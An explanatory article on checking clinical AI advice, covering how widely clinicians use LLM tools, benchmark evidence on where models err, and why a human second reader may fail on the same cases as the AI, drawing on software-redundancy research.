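# Checking clinical AI advice when its errors are spread across cases

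## How clinical AI gives advice and how medicine checks for error

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis, a test to order or a treatment to start. Its simplest forms have existed for decades, such as the alert a hospital computer shows when a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. Newer forms use artificial intelligence (AI) and advise on many more of a clinician's daily decisions. Most of their advice is sound, but some is harmful. Medicine usually guards against the occasional bad decision by having a second person review it, and most plans for making AI advice safe use the same method. How much a second review helps depends on how the errors are distributed across cases and whether the reviewer tends to miss the same ones.

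### Two kinds of clinical AI

The older kind of clinical AI reads images. A developer trains the system for one task, such as finding signs of cancer on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) or bleeding on a head scan. The input is always the same sort of picture, and the output is a score, a mark on the picture, or a yes or no. This narrow task makes the system's accuracy fairly easy to measure, since a biopsy or the patient's later history usually shows whether the answer was right. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorised 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025, and its radiology panel had reviewed 1,094 of them, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a company's announcement of a peer-reviewed study. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*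 reports that researchers reviewed 1,357 cleared devices and found only three that anyone had evaluated for outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

The newer kind is the large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers in free text. A clinician types in a description of the patient and gets back a paragraph or a page suggesting possible diagnoses, tests, and drugs with their doses. The program isn't limited to one task, so a clinician can ask it about a child's rash and then about a transplanted kidney. Some clinicians use general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude, and others use medical products such as OpenEvidence, which draw on the medical literature and cite it.

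*The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) contrasts LLMs with older decision support, which typically returned one fixed output such as a risk score. An LLM can answer the same question differently on a second try, and its answer also depends on how the clinician words the question. Its prose sounds confident even when the model's internal certainty is low. Clinicians also consult it in private, often instead of talking to a colleague who might have objected.

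American regulation treats the two kinds differently. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. Software that analyses a medical image, or a signal such as a heart tracing, counts as a device. Software that works from written medical information can fall outside the definition if it offers a health professional recommendations and lets that person review the basis for them, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the program. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against a program that suggests a specific antibiotic from the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the same program also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it would be a device under full oversight. For much written advice, the law therefore relies on clinicians being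 able to review the basis for a recommendation and actually doing so.

### How many clinicians use these tools

The best usage data come from OpenEvidence, because they record what clinicians did rather than what they remember doing. A study of these data, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026, covered about 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. About half of the queries (51.9%) concerned clinical decisions, more often treatment than diagnosis. About 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that the average active user sent 39.5 queries in June 2026, which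 works out to about 28 million queries that month. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's authors, but did not fund the study.

Surveys also give high percentages, but they count almost any use of AI at work, including for billing codes. Reports of the same survey can also give different totals. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, reports that 81% of nearly 1,700 doctors in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey use AI, while TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* reports 72% of 2,051. The breakdown by task is more useful, with 39% using AI to summarise research and standards of care and only 17% using it for help with diagnosis.

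HealthDay's *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 89% of the 1,007 clinicians in a West Health-Gallup survey had used AI for work in the past year, while 20% had some formal training in it. The share using AI was lower in a survey of 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries by the publisher Elsevier, where 49% said they use an AI tool for work, according to Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance*. Of those users, 56% often or always use general chatbots and 34% often or always use tools made for clinical work.

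### One consultation, from complaint to plan

Hunton and colleagues describe a second-year resident in emergency medicine (a doctor still in specialist training) who sees a young patient with several weeks of recurring fever, pain that moves from joint to joint, and a rash that comes and goes. The resident has no experience of such a case and may turn to an AI tool. Suppose, extending their example, that the patient has an infected heart valve, which can kill if untreated.

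The first error can occur before anyone opens the software. For example, a patient may not think to mention a heart murmur that a doctor heard years ago, and the resident may miss it in a noisy department. A supervising physician who examines the patient again may catch the murmur.

Then the resident picks a tool and types a question. A short summary leaves out facts, so the model can't take them into account. If the resident pastes in the whole record instead, the murmur may be there among forty other facts with nothing to mark it as important. A careful resident rereads the question before sending it and considers what a specialist would want to know. Some tools built into the patient's electronic record use it to show a recommendation without the clinician asking a question, so the clinician may have thought less about the case by the time the advice arrives.

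The model now answers confidently that an inflammatory disease is likely and that the patient should start a steroid. It leaves out blood cultures, the test that would show bacteria in the blood. The resident cannot tell from the answer whether the model erred or the missing murmur misled it. For the first time, the resident can check the advice itself, by comparing it with a guideline, opening the cited papers, or passing it to a second AI system for review. But the resident has to want to check. Unease normally makes clinicians slow down and look harder, and Hunton and colleagues warn that a fluent answer may remove that unease even though the question is unresolved.

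If the resident accepts the advice, other people may still catch an error in it. The supervisor hears the plan and may object. The pharmacist sees the steroid order and may ask whether anyone has ruled out an infection, but is much less likely to notice that nobody ordered blood cultures, because a missing order doesn't appear on the screen. Once the resident records the plan, the next doctor reads "probable inflammatory disease" in the notes and may take it as settled. The remaining chance to catch the error is the follow-up visit, when the fever has not gone away and someone may reconsider the diagnosis.

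### Omission, commission and how researchers score advice

In this story, the model made an error of commission when it recommended a steroid the patient should not be given, and an error of omission when it left out blood cultures the patient needed.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the severe errors in LLMs' medical advice were omissions. It tested 31 LLMs on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice. No patient received the models' recommendations. Each case came with a menu of possible actions, such as a urine test with a culture if needed, or five days of a named antibiotic, and the study recorded which of them each model recommended and which it left out. Omissions made up about half of all harmful errors and 76.6% of the severe ones. The 76.6% partly reflects how the menus were built, since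 a program choosing actions at random would have reached 63.9%. Even a program that only ever recommended reassurance made 29 severe errors over the 100 cases, about twice as many as the best models.

To identify errors, the researchers needed a reference standard, the expert judgement or later outcome against which they score advice as right or wrong. A biopsy can provide that standard for a suspicious shadow on a mammogram. Free-text advice rarely has such a firm standard, so researchers have to rely on opinion. Wu and colleagues drew on a panel of 29 physicians, mostly specialists, and collected three ratings for each of 4,249 possible actions. The raters agreed closely on 95.5% of the actions they classed as clearly appropriate or clearly inappropriate. They classed a middle group of actions as uncertain. Real questions are also messier than examination questions, so Feng, Patel and colleagues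 (2026) used 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had sent to OpenEvidence for their blinded evaluation, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*.

### Ten thousand consultations

An invented example makes it easier to compare checks. Clinicians ask an AI system for advice in 10,000 consultations. The advice is harmful in 200 of them (2%) and acceptable in the other 9,800.

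The 2% in the example is a round number, not an estimate. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the share of cases with at least one severely harmful error ranged from about 9% for the best model to 22% for the worst. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones have since surpassed them. The cases were also harder than many seen in an ordinary clinic, since a doctor had asked a specialist for help with them. The example counts consultations rather than errors, and the two counts can differ widely. The weakest models made about 40 severe errors, but in at most about 22 of the 100 cases.

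Now add a checker who looks at all 10,000 pieces of advice. The checker's sensitivity is the share of the harmful ones that the checker catches, just as a radiologist who spots 8 of 10 cancers has a sensitivity of 80%. At 80%, the checker here catches 160 of the 200 and lets 40 through. A false alarm is a warning about advice that was in fact acceptable, such as a warning about a "missing" blood test that the patient had last week. If the checker raises one on 5% of the acceptable advice, that makes 490 false alarms:

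| | Harmful advice | Acceptable advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker warns | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Checker stays silent | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

So a checker that sounds good on both counts is wrong in three warnings out of four, because acceptable advice outnumbers harmful advice by 49 to 1 and even a low rate of false alarms produces many false warnings. Someone has to deal with each warning, and even a correct one doesn't help a patient until someone acts on it. A clinician who repeatedly finds nothing wrong may stop looking.

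### The checks medicine already uses

Hospitals have a good deal of redundancy, which means that a second person or system does or checks the same work so that one failure alone does not reach the patient. In many breast-screening programmes, one radiologist, the first reader, examines a mammogram and decides whether the woman should come back for more tests. A second reader then judges the same images, often without knowing the first reader's decision.

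A pharmacist who reviews a prescription compares the drug and dose with the patient's allergies, kidney function and other medicines, without repeating the doctor's diagnosis. Many hospitals ask two nurses to check a dose of insulin or another high-risk drug before one of them gives it. Before an operation, the surgical team stops and uses a checklist to confirm aloud the patient, the operation and the side of the body. The checklist requires no additional expert, because the people already in the room use it to check a few things they might otherwise take for granted.

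Many of these checks are based on the assumption that people make errors in predictable places and at predictable times. Nurses double-check insulin but not every paracetamol tablet, because mistakes with insulin are easy to make and dangerous. The surgical checklist includes the side of the body because surgeons have operated on the wrong one. The times are predictable too. Hunton and colleagues list heavy workload, lack of sleep, burnout and too much information among the conditions that lead to errors in clinical reasoning. They add that clinicians are generally accurate at recognising when a problem is at or beyond the edge of their expertise. When a doctor is tired or facing an unfamiliar disease, the risk is visible, often to the doctor too, and the hospital can have a second person check the work.

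The second reading of mammograms does not depend on that assumption. Where a screening programme uses it, two radiologists read every woman's images because nobody can predict which ones the first will get wrong. This takes up a second radiologist's time on thousands of normal mammograms. If the 200 harmful answers in the example were mostly about, say, drug doses for small children, a hospital could send those consultations to a pharmacist and leave the rest unchecked. If they are scattered across all 10,000, as some argue AI errors are, the hospital, like the screening programme, has no obvious way to choose which cases to leave unchecked.

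## What it means for errors to be spread across cases

Bruce Schneier, who works on computer security, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025) that AI errors are scattered. Their subject is how people catch mistakes, and they discuss AI in general, with hospitals as one of several examples. The essay gives reasons and examples but no measurements, so testing its claim requires other people's data.

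### The argument, step by step

Schneier and Sanders think it is fairly easy to guess when and where a person will make mistakes. Mistakes cluster at the edge of what someone knows, so a student who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. They are more common when the person is tired or distracted. They also tend to come with admissions of ignorance. For example, the same student will often answer a calculus question with "I don't know".

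Other institutions, like hospitals, have built their checks around these habits. Casinos, for example, rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long.

Schneier and Sanders argue that LLM errors lack these patterns. The errors come at seemingly random times and don't cluster around particular topics, so a model might be as likely to make a mistake in calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. Models don't get tired, and they sound as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. If all this is true, a check that concentrates on hard subjects or long shifts, or that waits for the worker to express doubt, will miss many AI errors. Schneier and Sanders conclude that society needs new kinds of checks.

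They keep some of the old checks, since they expect that making an LLM double-check its own work will prevent some errors. They also suggest repeatedly asking the LLM the same question in slightly different words and combining the answers, a check no human worker would tolerate.

They also admit that some LLM errors look rather human. LLMs, like people answering an opinion poll, react to the wording of a question. They favour familiar names over rare ones, and some lose track of facts in the middle of a long document. These last two tendencies count against the argument, because a checker could watch for rare subjects and for facts buried in long documents.

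### Three claims in one

Calling errors "random" here can mean three things, any of which can be true without the others. The first is that the type of case does not predict the error, which is the strict meaning of "scattered." This makes it hard to choose which cases to review. The second is that errors come and go when someone repeats the question, so asking twice can help catch them. The third is that the model's confidence does not drop when it is wrong, so a reviewer can't simply start with the lowest-confidence answers.

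Errors can be spread evenly across cases and still recur in the same cases each time the AI system is asked. In the invented example of 10,000 consultations, suppose the 200 with harmful advice are spread evenly over every specialty and patient group, and two hospitals each put all 10,000 questions to their AI system a second time. At the first hospital, the same 200 patients get the same harmful advice again. At the second, every answer has an independent 2% chance of being harmful, so there are again about 200 harmful answers, but only about four patients get one in both rounds (2% of 200). Although the errors are equally scattered in both hospitals, comparing the two rounds would expose nearly all of them at the second hospital and none at the first.

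A model can get the same case wrong every time because something in the case triggers the error. The history may contain a detail that suggests the wrong disease, or the model's training text may have contained little about a rare drug. These triggers can occur in any specialty. Mammograms have a similar problem, since some cancers are hard for both radiologists and software to detect.

### How to test for scatter

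Even when errors are scattered, the number of errors varies by chance from one specialty to another. Suppose ten specialties each have 1,000 consultations and a true error rate of 2%. Each should have about 20 errors. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the chance variation, is √(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of consultations and p is the error rate. Here it is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4, so about 95% of the counts should fall between roughly 11 and 29.

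A count of 27 errors is 1.6 standard deviations above the expected count. A given specialty will reach 27 by luck about one time in 13, so with ten specialties there is a slightly better than even chance that at least one will. A manager who sees 27 errors in cardiology therefore has no reason yet to suspect a particular problem with the AI's cardiology advice. A count of 60 is nine standard deviations above the expected count, which is too far to be explained by luck.

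The chi-squared test covers all the specialties together. For each one, you square the gap between the actual and expected number of errors and divide by the expected number. You do the same for the correct answers, then add everything up. If errors really are scattered across ten specialties, the total should be about 9, and it should exceed 17 only one time in 20.

*Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians* reports counts that can be used to test whether errors cluster by specialty. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, answered 1,426 questions about clinical cases. It got 49 of 766 wrong in internal medicine, 3 of 87 in major surgery, 9 of 108 in paediatrics, 2 of 75 in psychiatry and 18 of 390 in a group of smaller specialties. These counts are consistent with scattered errors, even though the error rates range from 2.7% to 8.3%. The chi-squared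 total is 5.1, and with five groups it would have to pass 9.5 to count as evidence of clustering.

The human errors do too. Clinicians who had answered the same questions on Medscape got 214 wrong, and their total is 7.2, also below 9.5. The claim that human errors cluster could still be true, because it is about individuals. A psychiatrist is weak at surgery, for example, but such weak spots may cancel out when the answers of many clinicians from different specialties are combined. An LLM's answers come from a single model, but it learned from text by people in every specialty, which may have a similar effect.

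Errors can also appear scattered because the test is too small. If the invented example had only 100 consultations per specialty, the expected count would fall to 2 errors in each. A specialty with three times the usual error rate would then average 6 errors, but more than a quarter of the time it would have 4 or fewer, and a count of 4 is not unusual when 2 are expected.

Badly chosen categories can hide a cluster however large the test is. Suppose that in each of the ten specialties, 50 of the 1,000 consultations concern drug doses for small children, and most of the errors are there:

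| Consultations in each specialty | Number | Harmful answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses for small children | 50 | 16 | 32% |
| Everything else | 950 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

A table by specialty shows 20 errors in every row, but a table of the same errors by patient age and type of question shows a very dangerous cluster. The errors could also gather at one stage of a hospital stay, which the specialty table would not reveal either. The opposite mistake is to keep slicing the data until some slice looks bad, because with enough slices, one will look bad by chance. A cluster found this way needs confirming on new cases.

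### Specialties, and why the weak one keeps changing

NOHARM, the benchmark that Wu and colleagues built from doctors' written questions to specialists, covers ten specialties, from allergy to pulmonology (lung medicine). That range suits the test, but the benchmark has only ten cases in each specialty. A model that makes a severe error in 10% of cases would average one such case per specialty. By chance alone, about a third of the specialties would have none and about a quarter would have two or more.

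The 2026 version of NOHARM adds 1,000 variants of the original 100 cases. For each case, specialists picked ten changes that should not affect the right advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. The variants help less with the specialty question than their number suggests, because models tend to score similarly on all versions of a case. Wu and colleagues put the intraclass correlation, which measures this similarity and reaches 1 when all versions score the same, at 0.5 to 0.85. By the usual formula, 1,100 tasks with scores this closely correlated give about as much information as 120 to 180 unrelated ones.

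Larger tests do find differences between specialties. *OpenMedEval*, which put 326,000 medical questions to 172 open models, reports that accuracy varies substantially by specialty, though less so for models that reason before they answer. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), models did well in emergency medicine and gastroenterology but poorly in dentistry, paediatric surgery and allergy. According to the study, this is likely because the training data contain more about common conditions. If so, LLMs make more errors on topics they have learned less about, much as people do.

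This is hard to act on because the weakest specialty differs from test to test. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), neurology was the easiest specialty, with a score of 0.95 out of 1, and radiology was the hardest, at 0.65. The uncertainty ranges around those two scores don't come close to overlapping, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

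Yet eight of the nine models did worst in neurology in *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), which asks about situations that clinical guidelines do not cover. GPT-5.2 got 23.5% of the neurology questions right, against 56.7% in internal medicine. The neurology percentages look like fractions of 17, so the test probably had only 17 neurology questions. Neurology also came last in *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025), based on 39 answers, three from each of 13 models.

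The difficulty of lung medicine also varies from test to test. It was the hardest specialty in *Hx2Dx* (2026), where seven models had to take the patient's history in conversation before making a diagnosis. The models averaged 26.9% in lung medicine and about 36% in the three largest specialties. But in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, where models had to find mistakes in prescriptions, lung medicine was the easiest of ten specialties, apparently because its drug protocols are so standardised.

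Even the nine-point gap in *Hx2Dx* is weaker evidence than it looks. With 55 lung cases, the standard deviation for a single model is about 6.5 percentage points, so the gap is about 1.4 standard deviations. Most of the models did badly, but this adds little evidence because all seven worked on the same 55 cases.

Radiology is the best candidate for a lasting weak spot. It was also the hardest specialty for all but one of the models tested on Spain's examination for specialist training in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026). According to the study, though, a single difference can come down to a few questions, because each specialty had between 10 and 119.

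Error rates differ between specialties, so the claim that errors don't cluster by topic is too strong. But a hospital can't rely on a published table to choose which specialty's cases to review, because the weakest specialty depends on the task and the questions. It would need error counts for its own tool on the tasks it uses the tool for.

### Asking the same question again

Checking whether errors come and go is easier, because anyone can ask a model the same question twice. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) ran 13 decision models three times each on 1,273 examination questions. A decision model picks from a fixed list of options and gives a probability for each. The share of questions on which a model gave the same answer all three times ranged from 92.3% to 100%. The most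 accurate model, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, gave the same wrong answers to 137 questions and failed to answer the same two others in every run, so asking again would not have revealed those errors.

Models that write free text look much less consistent. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, worded its answer differently on up to 99% of runs, though different wording doesn't necessarily mean different advice. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compared the decisions themselves, with ten runs per case, and found that 11 of the 12 models made the same decision all ten times on at least half of the cases. How much a model's decisions varied on a case was almost unrelated to how much physicians disagreed about it, so a consistent answer doesn't mean the case was easy.

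Results can vary more between runs when tasks are more complicated. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on tasks based on patients' hospital data, such as predicting which service would treat the patient next. Any two runs scored the same on about 80% to 92% of the questions. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) repeatedly gave 14 commercial AI deployments the same prompts, and 12 of the deployments changed at least one assessment, though they were assessing paperwork about devices rather than giving advice about patients.

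On this evidence, most answers stay the same and a minority change, which weakens the case for asking repeatedly. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 200 radiology questions up to 20 times each and took the most common answer. When the models had no reference material, this raised accuracy from 79.3% to 80.0% and reduced high-risk errors, meaning wrong choices that could plausibly cause real harm or delay, from 9.4% to 9.1%.

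High-risk errors were nearly as stable as correct answers. On a scale where 100 means every repeat gave the same answer, correct answers averaged 94.9 and high-risk errors 87.8 across all 34 models.

Schneier and Sanders proposed asking the question in different words each time, but Wind and colleagues repeated the same prompt. In NOHARM, every model did worse on the variants, whose extra details should have changed nothing, so at least some errors depend on how the case is presented. Rewording may work better because, unlike plain repetition, it could exploit this.

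Wind and colleagues also give the clearest picture of errors concentrated in particular cases. The average high-risk error rate across the 34 models was 12.0%, but more than half of the models made such an error on each of the 15 worst questions. Those questions were 7.5% of the total and accounted for about 46% of all high-risk errors. Most often they were chest cases, but they also included brain, abdominal and musculoskeletal cases. A hospital that sorted its scans by body part would therefore find dangerous errors in several groups. Nearly half of those errors would come from a few cases that nobody could have identified without already knowing the answers.

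### Does confidence give the error away?

The confidence a model states when asked is mostly unhelpful for finding its errors. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* had four models rate their confidence in each answer, and 88% to 94% of the wrong answers came with a score of 8 or higher. GPT-4o, an older model, got 71 questions wrong and gave 67 of those answers a high score, so a reviewer who read only its low-confidence answers would have found four errors. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) summarizes the research and likewise describes self-reported confidence as a poor guide to correctness in radiology and other specialties.

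The probabilities that decision models compute are much more informative. One of the models that Freyer and colleagues tested, JEV, got 149 of the 1,273 questions wrong. It gave 877 of its answers a probability of at least 0.90, and only 15 of those were wrong. The other 396 answers, about a third of the total, contained the remaining 134 errors, so someone who reviewed only those answers would see about 90% of the errors.

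This depends heavily on the model. Solar Decide Flash was also at least 90% sure of 752 answers, and 96 of those were wrong. Confidence is also easy to assign on this test, because each question has four options and one right answer. A page of free-text advice has no single probability of being right, and it is hard to see how a model could assign low confidence to a blood test it never mentioned.

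A model can also be underconfident on average but overconfident in one type of case. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was usually underconfident, with 100% accuracy and 75% to 85% confidence in most conditions. When signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression competed, it was right in four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 73%. Nine trials are weak evidence, but real clinics see many patients who fit two diagnoses.

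Schneier and Sanders are therefore right that clinicians usually see fluent text with an equally confident tone throughout. They overstate the problem if they mean that the machine contains no usable warning.

### The kinds of error that recur

Sorting errors by what went wrong gives a much clearer pattern than sorting them by specialty. The current version of NOHARM, by Wu and colleagues, reports on 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that search the medical literature before answering. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and that share tended to be larger for weaker systems.

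Some of that 80% comes from the scoring. The menus were tilted towards omissions, and the grading software often counted a step as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the advice might have added automatically. But weaker systems leave out more, which a bias in the menus can't explain.

Error rates can also vary with the urgency of the case. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health tool for the public, on 60 written cases from 21 areas of medicine, each in 16 versions. The tool did well on cases of intermediate urgency. However, it rated 52% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians article *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall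 Short*. The study's abstract, as given in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, lists 48% and 35% for the same two groups, which appear to be the shares the tool got right.

epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the tool recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis but missed diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) and breathing that was starting to fail. When the case description played down the symptoms, the odds of a shift towards less urgent care were 11.7 times as high. The patient's race and gender had no significant effect. Grouping these errors by urgency would therefore show a pattern that grouping them by race or gender would miss.

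All of this evidence comes from written cases and exam questions, so it shows how the systems fail on those tests, not how often patients are harmed. The claim that AI errors are scattered is fairly well supported for medical topics, where differences exist but change from one test to the next. It is poorly supported for kinds of error. Missing steps and emergencies without the textbook signs can come up in any specialty, so a hospital would gain little by assigning its reviewers to one department. It could gain more by having them check any answer for omissions and consider whether the patient could be sicker than the description suggests.

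## When a second check fails on the same cases as the first

A reviewer who looks for omissions and hidden emergencies prevents harm only by noticing the ones the AI missed. Reviewers have weak spots too, and if theirs match the AI's, both will tend to get the same cases wrong. Choosing between their answers can't correct those errors.

Independent errors, by contrast, coincide only as often as chance predicts. Suppose the AI gives harmful advice in 200 of the same 10,000 consultations (2%), and a clinician who works through every case without seeing the AI's answer is wrong in 1,000 (10%). If the errors are independent, the clinician is also wrong in 10% of the AI's 200 bad cases, or 20. In the other 180, the clinician has the right answer, but somebody still has to notice the disagreement and settle it correctly.

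### Why errors coincide

The usual reason for a worse result is that some cases are harder than others. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 cases are hard. The clinician is wrong in 55% of the hard cases and 5% of the easy ones, which is still 10% overall. The AI is wrong in 11% of the hard cases and 1% of the easy ones, which is still 2% overall. The two never communicate, and their errors are independent within each group, but both are wrong in about 60 hard cases (1,000 × 0.11 × 0.55) and 4 or 5 easy ones, or about 65 in all. The clinician is right in 90% of all cases but catches only 135 of the AI's 200 errors, or 67.5%.

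The general formula is:

P(both wrong) = P(AI wrong) × P(clinician wrong) + Cov(a, b)

Here a is the AI's chance of getting a particular case wrong, and b is the clinician's. If they don't consult each other, the chance that both are wrong on that case is a × b. The overall rate at which both are wrong is the average of a × b over all the cases. That equals the average of a times the average of b, plus a remainder called the covariance.

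Multiplying the average error rates gives the result expected by chance, 2% × 10% = 0.2%, or 20 cases. To get the covariance, you subtract the AI's average chance of error from its chance of error on each case, do the same for the clinician, multiply the two differences, and average the products over all cases. The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for one reader tend to be hard for the other, negative if they tend to be easy for the other, and zero if difficulty for one has no linear relation to difficulty for the other. In the example it is 0.45%, which adds 45 shared errors to the 20 expected by chance.

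The next table pairs the same clinician with three AI systems, each of which is wrong in exactly 200 cases:

| AI's error rate on easy cases | AI's error rate on hard cases | Covariance | Cases both get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0 | 20 |
| 1% | 11% | 0.45% | 65 |
| 2.2% | 0.2% | −0.09% | 11 |

A hospital that compared only the accuracy of the three systems would find no difference between them.

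The formula comes from software engineering. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to improve the safety of critical programs, such as those that control aircraft, by having several teams write the same program separately and putting the results to a vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what this could achieve if all the teams came from the same pool of programmers. Every program then has the same chance of failing on a given input, so a equals b and the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative. The programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

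Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. The two conditions are equally likely, and the same one always applies to both coins. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall. If the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25% of throws, but they do so in 26%.

The gap can be far larger when failures are rare, so a low error rate is not evidence that errors are independent. In another of their invented examples, a program failed on about 2 inputs in 10,000, all of them among the hardest 1%. A vote among five programs cut the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas a calculation that assumed independence gave a reduction of more than 100,000-fold.

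Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. What is hard under one method may be easier under another, so a and b can differ, which gives the version of the formula with a covariance. This version fits a clinician and an LLM better, since they reach their answers in very different ways. The covariance could in theory be negative, in which case the pair would do better than independence predicts. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), reviewing this work in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming this in a real application.

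### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently, which many engineers had assumed without a proper test. They gave 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a program that reads radar signals and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random trials before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million test cases and compared the output with that of a program they had good reason to trust.

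Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Knight and Leveson's statistics imply that this would have happened on only about 126 tests if the programs had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

Programs from Virginia often failed on the same tests as programs from Irvine, so the students' universities don't explain the shared failures. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed all of them too. The Irvine program failed fewer than one test in a thousand overall, so most people would have judged it an excellent backup, but it could not have caught any of the Virginia program's failures.

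Some shared mistakes came from misunderstanding the problem. For example, the programs had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these two possibilities. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of their code differed. The first program failed on every case where the second did.

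The experiment was limited to one problem, programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and mostly inexperienced programmers. Supporters of the voting method criticised it, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Still, one clear counterexample is enough to show that separate work doesn't guarantee independent errors.

A second or third program can still be useful. From the same data, Knight and Leveson calculated how reliable every possible group of three programs would have been if it had decided by majority vote. On average, as Littlewood and colleagues point out, the groups were ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs. So redundancy usually helps, but nobody can work out how much from the separate error rates alone.

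### What scattered errors would mean for a second reader

Scattered errors, which Schneier and Sanders presented as a problem for anyone who has to check an AI's work, would help a clinician who checks every case. If the AI has the same 2% chance of error on every case, a never departs from its average, so the covariance is zero however uneven the clinician's abilities are. The clinician in the example would then catch 180 of the 200 errors, which is the number expected from the two error rates and the most possible without a negative covariance.

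The evidence for scatter shows errors spread across medical topics, but a count by specialty can hide hard cases, just as it hid the drug doses for small children. If each of ten specialties has 100 of the 1,000 hard cases, the AI makes 20 errors in every specialty. The two readers still share 65 errors in total rather than 20, because both struggle with the same 100 cases in each specialty.

Littlewood and colleagues give the mathematics for this, splitting the covariance into one part from differences between groups of cases and another from differences within them. Spreading errors evenly over the groups makes the first part zero but doesn't necessarily reduce the second. They expected the second part to be positive in most software, since inputs of one kind tend to cause similar problems for different designers.

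There are good reasons to expect the same in medicine. If nobody has recorded the heart murmur of the patient with the infected valve, the resident and the AI reason from the same incomplete history. A disease that looks like a more common one may also mislead them both. LLMs learn from text that doctors wrote, so they may have picked up some of the same habits of thought.

But some causes of doctors' errors have nothing to do with the case. A doctor at the end of a night shift may overlook an obvious drug interaction that an AI would spot immediately. An LLM may invent a reference, or change its answer because the same facts were given in a different order, even in a case that any doctor would find easy. Mistakes like these add nothing to the covariance, and the more of them there are, the closer the doctor's and the AI's errors come to being independent.

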